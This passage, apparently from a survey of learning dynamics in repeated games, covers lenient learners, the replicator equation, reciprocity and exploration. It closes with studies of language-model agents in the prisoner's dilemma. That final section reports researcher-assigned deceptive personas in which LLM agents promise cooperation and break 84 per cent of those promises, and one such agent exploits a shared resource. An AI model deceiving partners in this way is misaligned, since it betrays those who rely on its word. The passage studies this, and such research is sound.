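The partners ran with default settings, which probably lowered some of these numbers. But the defaults cannot explain SOoN's result in Climb, because SOoN used them there when it succeeded in all 10,000 runs with itself. Two rules can therefore fail almost every time when paired with each other, even if each almost never fails when paired with itself.

A likely cause is timing. LMRL2 chooses almost at random for many hundreds of rounds while its temperatures fall. Against a random partner, the simplest version of SOoN's rule values a at about −0.6 and c at 2.8 for the row agent, so SOoN moves toward c before LMRL2 has settled on an action. Distributed Q-learning never lowers its estimates, so it keeps choosing a for however long LMRL2 takes to settle.

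A faster partner can even help. Pairing distributed Q-learning with LMRL2 worked better than pairing two LMRL2 agents in two of the games with several states. In one of these games, two joint actions are equally good. Distributed Q-learning commits to one of them early, so LMRL2 only has to learn the best reply to a partner that no longer changes.

### Partners that profit from leniency

Some partners gain by cheating an agent that trusts them. Suppose an agent can trust its partner or play safe. As in the stag hunt, the agent earns 4 if it trusts and the partner honours that trust, 1 if it trusts and the partner cheats, and 3 if it plays safe. The partner earns 3 by honouring the agent's trust, 5 by cheating, and 1 if the agent plays safe.

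An ordinary learner trusts only a partner that honours its trust more than two thirds of the time, so the partner can earn at most about 3.67 a round. A lenient learner with κ = 5 needs only 20 per cent. A partner that honours its trust in one round in four therefore keeps the learner's trust and earns 4.5 a round, while the learner earns 1.75 instead of the 3 it could get by playing safe. At κ = 25, honouring its trust in one round in twenty is enough, and the learner earns 1.15.

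*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* calls an agent robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative. In this game, that evidence is low rewards, most of which a lenient learner discards. The partner can profit for long only if it limits how often it cheats. A simple learner would cheat more and more often, until the lenient agent also learned to play safe. Forgiving strategies such as generous tit-for-tat, which cooperates after some of its partner's defections, respond to the partner's moves and can withhold cooperation.

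Fading leniency limits the loss but does not prevent it. With the setting Wei and Luke used for Penalty, an LMRL2 agent would trust the one-in-four partner about 440 times before playing safe began to look better. With their setting for Climb, it would do so about 3,700 times, and it loses 1.25 on average in each of those rounds. The agent cannot tell in advance whether its partner is a beginner who will improve or a cheat.

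Leniency also slows an agent's response to a partner that changes its behaviour. If a reliable partner begins to cheat, a learner with a fixed κ of 25 keeps trusting until the partner honours its trust in fewer than 4.3 per cent of rounds, and it updates only once every 25 rounds. An LMRL2 agent, by contrast, can run out of leniency. Its temperatures only fall in a repeated game, so if a beginner replaces its experienced partner, it has no leniency left for the beginner's mistakes.

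## What changes when agents can react to past play?

Agents that remember past rounds can respond to defection by withholding cooperation. The replicator equation still applies to them if it tracks the growth and decline of strategies for the whole repeated game instead of single actions. Such a strategy is a rule that specifies what to do after every possible history.

### Always defect against tit-for-tat

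If the game continues with probability δ after each round, it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is 10 at δ = 0.9 and 2.5 at δ = 0.6. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, divide the expected total reward by this average length, which keeps rewards on the scale of a single round.

Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, so against an agent that always defects it earns 0 in the first round and 1 in every later one, or δ on average. The defector earns 5 once and then 1, or 5 − 4δ on average. The row strategy's rewards are therefore:

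| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | δ |
| Always defect | 5 − 4δ | 1 |

If a share z of the population plays tit-for-tat, that strategy earns 3z + δ(1 − z) and always defecting earns (5 − 4δ)z + (1 − z). Tit-for-tat therefore spreads when

z > (1 − δ) / (3δ − 1)

The threshold is 1/17 at δ = 0.9 and 1/2 at δ = 0.6. When δ is 1/2 or less, the threshold reaches 1 and defection always wins.

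At δ = 0.9 the four rewards are 3, 0.9, 1.4 and 1, so the choice between the two strategies is a stag hunt with tit-for-tat in the place of stag. Memory has turned a game with one bad equilibrium into a fairly easy coordination problem. Two separate learners that choose between the strategies and update after every complete game reach mutual tit-for-tat from about 99 per cent of starting points in the square at δ = 0.9, and from half of them at δ = 0.6. But learning is slower, because each update takes a whole repeated game.

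### From defection to reciprocity and back

Adding a third strategy, always cooperate, makes mutual cooperation less secure. Always cooperate earns the same as tit-for-tat when nobody defects, but less when defectors are present, because it keeps cooperating while they earn 5 in every round. With δ = 0.9, defectors can invade a population of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators once more than 4/9 of it cooperates unconditionally.

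Under the replicator equation alone, this does not produce a cycle. The ratio of tit-for-tat to always cooperate rises as long as any defectors remain, so no path can return to its starting point. Each path ends either at universal defection or at a mixture of the two cooperative strategies, which stops changing because both earn the same payoff once the defectors are gone.

Chance keeps changing the mix of strategies in a finite population. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, studied such a population with occasional mutations, and it cycled from always defect to tit-for-tat, then to always cooperate, then back to always defect. They reduced tit-for-tat's payoff slightly to reflect its greater complexity. Once defectors are rare, this reduction makes tit-for-tat do slightly worse than always cooperate, so unconditional cooperators replace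 tit-for-tat players, and defectors then replace the cooperators.

The step out of defection is the hard one, because always defect is the only one of the three strategies that a player does strictly worse by abandoning when everyone else plays it. In a population of 100 at δ = 0.9, about six individuals must play tit-for-tat before it does better than always defect. Chance can produce that many. In an example from *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, a single tit-for-tat player among 99 defectors takes over the population with probability 1.3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage. The next step, from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation, needs no complexity cost in that model, because players sometimes make mistakes, and one mistaken defection between two tit-for-tat players can start a long exchange of retaliation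 that unconditional cooperators avoid.

Despite the cycle, a finite population spends most of its time at tit-for-tat if δ is large enough. How much to trust this result depends on which strategies are included. Two of the three here cooperate, so a population drifting at random would look cooperative two thirds of the time. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, therefore used all eight deterministic strategies that consider only the partner's last move, each made up of a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. When a mutation could turn any strategy into any other, tit-for-tat was still the most common strategy over a wide range of conditions. That range shrank sharply when a mutation could change only one of the three parts. Always defect and tit-for-tat differ in two parts, so no single mutation then leads from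 one to the other.

For a learning agent, exploration takes the place of mutation. A softmax learner that treats the eight strategies as unrelated actions can try any of them at any time, which matches the more favourable assumption. An agent that adjusts one part of its strategy at a time is closer to the less favourable one.

Including more strategies also changes the conditions for stability. Suspicious tit-for-tat, one of the eight, defects first and then copies its opponent's last move. Against tit-for-tat it earns 5 and 0 in turn, or 5/(1 + δ) on average. At δ = 0.6 that is 3.125, more than the 3 that tit-for-tat players earn from each other. Tit-for-tat is stable against suspicious tit-for-tat only when δ is at least 2/3, although 1/2 is enough against always defect.

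### Large basins need forgiveness

Any list of strategies leaves some out, so Dal Bó and Pujals (2012), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, asked which strategies keep a large basin of attraction under the replicator equation whatever the other strategies are. Their players are very patient and make a mistake with a small probability in each round. A strategy has a uniformly large basin if it can repel any mix of other strategies up to some fixed share of the population, and that share stays the same however patient the players are and however rare the mistakes.

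Always defect, grim and every other strategy that does not forgive fail this test. Grim cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. Win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last action after a reward of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1, can pass. Dal Bó and Pujals also prove that any symmetric strategy with a uniformly large basin must end up cooperating.

These strategies differ in how they perform when agents make mistakes. The table shows what happens in the long run when two agents with the same strategy each do the opposite of what they intend in 5 per cent of rounds.

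| Strategy of both agents | Rounds with mutual cooperation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 0.25% | 1.15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 25% | 2.25 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 82% | 2.78 |
| Always cooperate | 90% | 2.95 |

After one mistake, two grim players never return to cooperating with each other. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts them. With win-stay-lose-shift, the player that defected by mistake earns 5 and repeats its action, while the other earns 0 and switches, so both defect in the next round. Both then earn 1, switch, and cooperate again.

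With rewards of 3, 0, 5 and 1, however, defectors can invade win-stay-lose-shift. The strategy alternates between cooperating and defecting against a permanent defector, who earns 5 and 1 in turn. Because the 5 comes first, the defector earns more in total, for any δ below 1, than the steady 3 that win-stay-lose-shift players earn with each other. The positive result must therefore depend on a smaller reward for defecting against a cooperator. If that reward were 4, as in García and Traulsen's 2025 example, the defector would average about 2.5 in a long game and could not invade.

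Forgiving strategies also do well when players take turns instead of moving at the same time. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* applies the replicator equation to a fixed set of strategies, including Forgiver, which punishes a defection but then tries to restore cooperation. Adding mutation makes universal defection unstable, and the population moves on to grim. The grim equilibrium and a mixture in which Forgiver is the most common strategy both remain stable, so the outcome still depends on the starting point. These equilibria are stable only against strategies in the set. When strategies are unrestricted and players make no mistakes, any strategy has a neutral variant that differs only in situations that never arise, and such variants can allow other strategies to invade. According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, these variants keep the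 population cycling between cooperation and defection.

In the repeated snowdrift game, unconditional cooperators are much harder to remove, because cooperating with a defector pays more than mutual defection. Ramazi and Cao (2019), in *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games*, analysed always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat for any number of rounds. They proved that every path converges to an equilibrium, so this game has no cycles or chaos under the replicator equation. Whatever the payoffs, unconditional cooperators survive in the long run from some starting mixtures, which is not true of any of the other three strategies.

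For example, suppose that in each of ten rounds a player gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for cooperating with a defector and 0 for mutual defection. A population split evenly between unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors is stable, and everyone in it averages 2 per round. Either form of tit-for-tat would average 1.55 there. If tit-for-tat is common at the start, however, the population can settle on full cooperation, which gives everyone 3 per round. Conditional strategies can therefore increase cooperation, but they cannot enter every population.

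### Forgiveness is not leniency

Forgiveness and leniency both suggest overlooking a partner's bad behaviour, but forgiveness is a property of a strategy and leniency is a property of how an agent learns. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* defines forgiveness as resuming cooperation after an opponent reforms, and lists it among the four traits that the political scientist Robert Axelrod found in successful strategies. A forgiving agent sees the defection and may punish it before cooperating again, whereas a lenient learner need not know what its partner did.

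A lenient learner could settle on an unforgiving strategy such as grim, and an ordinary learner could settle on a forgiving one such as win-stay-lose-shift. Researchers have mostly studied leniency and forgiveness separately. Dal Bó and Pujals analyse forgiving strategies with ordinary average payoffs, while Panait and colleagues' lenient learners have no memory of their partner's moves.

The lenient payoff formula can be used to estimate roughly how leniency would affect agents that react to past play. Suppose an agent tries each strategy in κ complete games, each against a random partner, and keeps the highest result, measured by the expected reward per round. Leniency then helps cooperation when agents choose between tit-for-tat and always defect, though it doesn't in the memoryless prisoner's dilemma. It helps because tit-for-tat earns a high reward against itself, and keeping only the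 highest result ignores the low rewards it earns against defectors.

| Degree of leniency κ | Share of tit-for-tat needed, δ = 0.9 | Share needed, δ = 0.6 | Share of naive cooperators that lets defectors in, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 50% | 44% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 29% | 25% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 13% | 11% |

The last column shows the opposite effect. In a population of reciprocators and unconditional cooperators, a defector does well only against the unconditional cooperators. A lenient learner remembers those meetings and discards the rest, so it overrates defection. Leniency would therefore help reciprocity become established but also make it easier to undermine. The calculation also leaves out chance variation in the length of games. A learner that kept its best total reward would favour whatever strategy it used in the longest game.

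### Memory as a changing state

The agents described so far choose a complete strategy and stick to it for a whole game. A learner can instead adjust its reaction to each situation while it plays. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that remembers one round faces four situations, one for each combination of its own and its partner's last moves, and keeps a separate policy for each. The agents then play a stochastic game, which is a game with several states.

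The first replicator models of such games divided the space of policies into cells, each with its own fixed equation, and switched equations whenever learning crossed a border. Bloembergen and colleagues recount that this produced jumps that real learners do not show. Hennes and colleagues replaced it in 2009 with state-coupled replicator dynamics. Let xⱼ(s) be the probability that an agent picks action j in state s, and χ(s) the fraction of time that the game spends in that state under the current policies. Then

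dxⱼ(s)/dt = xⱼ(s) χ(s) [fⱼ(s) − f̄(s)]

Here fⱼ(s) is the long-run average reward of playing j in state s while policies in other states stay the same, and f̄(s) is the agent's average over its actions in s. The factor χ(s) slows learning in states the agents rarely visit. Changing the policy in one state also changes the time spent in all the others, and therefore the value of every action. In the tests that Bloembergen and colleagues cite, this model matched simple policy-based learners far better than the piecewise model did.

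For Q-learning with states, each estimate moves towards the immediate reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state:

Q(s, a) → Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₖ Q(s′, k) − Q(s, a)]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rounds. It plays the part of δ.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners with one round of memory can always get stuck in mutual defection, since defecting in every state is the best reply to a partner that does the same. With rewards of 3, 0, 5 and 1, they can also support cooperation if γ is above 1/2, by cooperating after mutual cooperation and defecting after anything else. This is a one-round version of grim. Exploration makes this cooperation rare. If both agents are ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, each plays the wrong action in 5 per cent of rounds. Mutual cooperation then lasts about ten rounds and returns only when both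 agents explore in the same round, which happens once in 400 rounds on average. As a result, both cooperate in only 2.5 per cent of rounds, even though both still rate cooperation highest after a round of mutual cooperation.

When defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff of 4 instead of 5, win-stay-lose-shift also becomes an equilibrium for γ sufficiently above 1/2, and agents with the same exploration cooperate with each other 82 per cent of the time. Memory and patience therefore make cooperation possible for these learners. Whether they reach it depends on their initial estimates, and how much of it survives exploration depends on whether their learned reactions are forgiving.

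### Exploration in stochastic games

Exploration can also help. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied actor–critic learners, which keep two things for every state: a policy (the actor) and estimates of what each action is worth (the critic). Their actors receive a bonus for randomness, with a weight η that plays the part of the exploration temperature τ. If the critic learns much faster than the actor, each state follows the selection-mutation equation, with long-run action values in place of immediate rewards. With two actions, the log-odds p of the first action in a state change at the rate

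dp/dt = D − ηp

where D is the first action's current advantage in value. The agent forgets past advantages over a time of about 1/η, so a strong preference lasts only if the action keeps earning it.

Geng and colleagues extend the volume argument for games with a single payoff table to stochastic games that meet their assumptions. Without exploration, the suitably weighted volume of a set of starting policies stays constant as the agents learn, so no equilibrium in which every action has positive probability can attract all nearby paths. With exploration, such an equilibrium becomes stable once η exceeds the fastest rate at which the agents' reactions to each other would amplify a small disturbance.

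Matching pennies with two states illustrates this. Matching coins reward the first agent in one state and the second agent in the other, and the state switches whenever the first agent plays heads. If the agents ignore the future, their policies cycle as in the ordinary game. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 and no exploration, their paths become chaotic. With exploration at η = 0.1, ten random starting policies all led to the equilibrium where both agents choose heads half the time. The simulations that Geng and colleagues compare with their equations use a policy step 100,000 times smaller than the critic's step, so the agreement is weak evidence about agents that change their policies as fast as their estimates.

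In their second game, mutual cooperation pays 4, defecting against a cooperator 5, cooperating with a defector −1 and mutual defection 0. Any defection ruins the environment. Both agents then earn nothing until it recovers, which takes 20 rounds on average. Let y be the partner's probability of cooperating, and V_A and V_B the value of being in the good and the ruined state. Cooperating is better than defecting by

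γy (V_A − V_B) − 1

Cooperating always lowers an agent's immediate payoff by 1, and it preserves the good state only if the partner cooperates too. The game is therefore another kind of stag hunt, in which both cooperation and defection can last.

At γ = 0.9, about half of all starting policies lead to cooperation when η = 0.5, and all of them do when η = 1.5. Cooperating is never worse than defecting by more than 1, so the log-odds of cooperating cannot settle below −1/η. At η = 0.5, agents can be stuck at a cooperation rate as low as 12 per cent. At η = 1.5, they cooperate at least 34 per cent of the time, which makes the good state valuable enough to protect, and both agents move on to nearly full cooperation. Too much exploration undoes the gain. At η = 5.5, the only resting point is close to random choice, with both agents cooperating about 51 per cent of the time.

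In the stag hunt, by contrast, exploration drives ordinary learners to hare, which earns more than stag against a random partner. In Geng and colleagues' game at γ = 0.9, cooperating earns about 0.1 more than defecting when both agents choose at random. At γ = 0.5 it earns about 0.44 less, and more exploration would not lead the agents to cooperate. Their result therefore depends on agents giving enough weight to future rewards and on the environment punishing defection for long enough, so it does not make exploration a general remedy.

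### Language models as strategies

In 2025 and 2026 several studies applied the same tools to large language models that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Each type in these populations is a prompt or an attitude, and its share grows if agents of that type earn more than average, as might happen if users copied successful agents. The models do not learn from one generation to the next.

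Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had the model Kimi-K2 write programs that play on its behalf. Each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. One type of agent aimed to maximise its reward, another to do so without deception, and a third to do so using deception where useful. They measured the average reward of every type against every other and put the results into the replicator equation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so which one emerges depends on the starting mixture. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, pure reward maximisers took over from every starting mixture.

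Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested whether messages change the basins. Copies of Gemma 3, a small open model with 12 billion parameters, played 30 rounds with a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona, and 10 per cent of their actions were reversed at random. Each pairing played only 15 games with messages and 15 without, so the researchers resampled the games 2,000 times and checked how often each outcome was stable. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86 per cent of samples and an all-deceptive one in 26 per cent. With messages, deceptive agents died out, and the benevolent persona was the stable outcome in 70 per cent of samples.

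Messages also made neutral agents more forgiving. Their probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9 to 22 per cent, since a partner could explain that a defection had been an accident. Deceptive agents used messages to promise cooperation and broke 84 per cent of those promises, but in a two-player game their victims could retaliate. In a four-player game with a shared resource, the victims could not exclude a cheat, and one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 a round with messages, compared with 3.76 without them.

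In the payoff table that Tirapongprasert and colleagues report, agents with the benevolent persona earn more than the other two types against every opponent, though they lead neutral agents by only 0.01 when the opponent is neutral. Benevolent agents earn just 1.90 a round when they play each other, compared with 2.33 for neutral agents. Selection would therefore replace a better-off population with a worse-off one, as it does in the memoryless prisoner's dilemma. Even with messages, benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only a third of rounds.

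Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, used finite populations of 12 agents instead of the replicator equation. Four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. When populations started with equal numbers of each type and there was no noise, cooperative agents won most often for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and 10 per cent of actions were reversed, aggressive agents took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on the model and prompt.

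Finite population size matters here as well, because aggressive agents can take over even when they earn less. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the standard prompt and no noise, cooperative strategies earned more than aggressive ones against all three types. Under the replicator equation, aggressive agents would die out in any mixture that contains some cooperative ones. In the simulations, they still took over in 2 per cent of runs that began with equal numbers and 12 per cent of runs that began with an aggressive majority.

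The scale of the rewards does not affect the paths of the replicator equation, but it does affect how language models play. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) pooled games by five models in five languages and found that they cooperated more as the payoffs grew into ordinary whole numbers. Over the same range, an evolutionary model with a finite population moved towards defection. A payoff table measured at one scale may therefore be a poor guide to which types of agent would spread at another, because the agents' behaviour changes with the numbers in the prompt.
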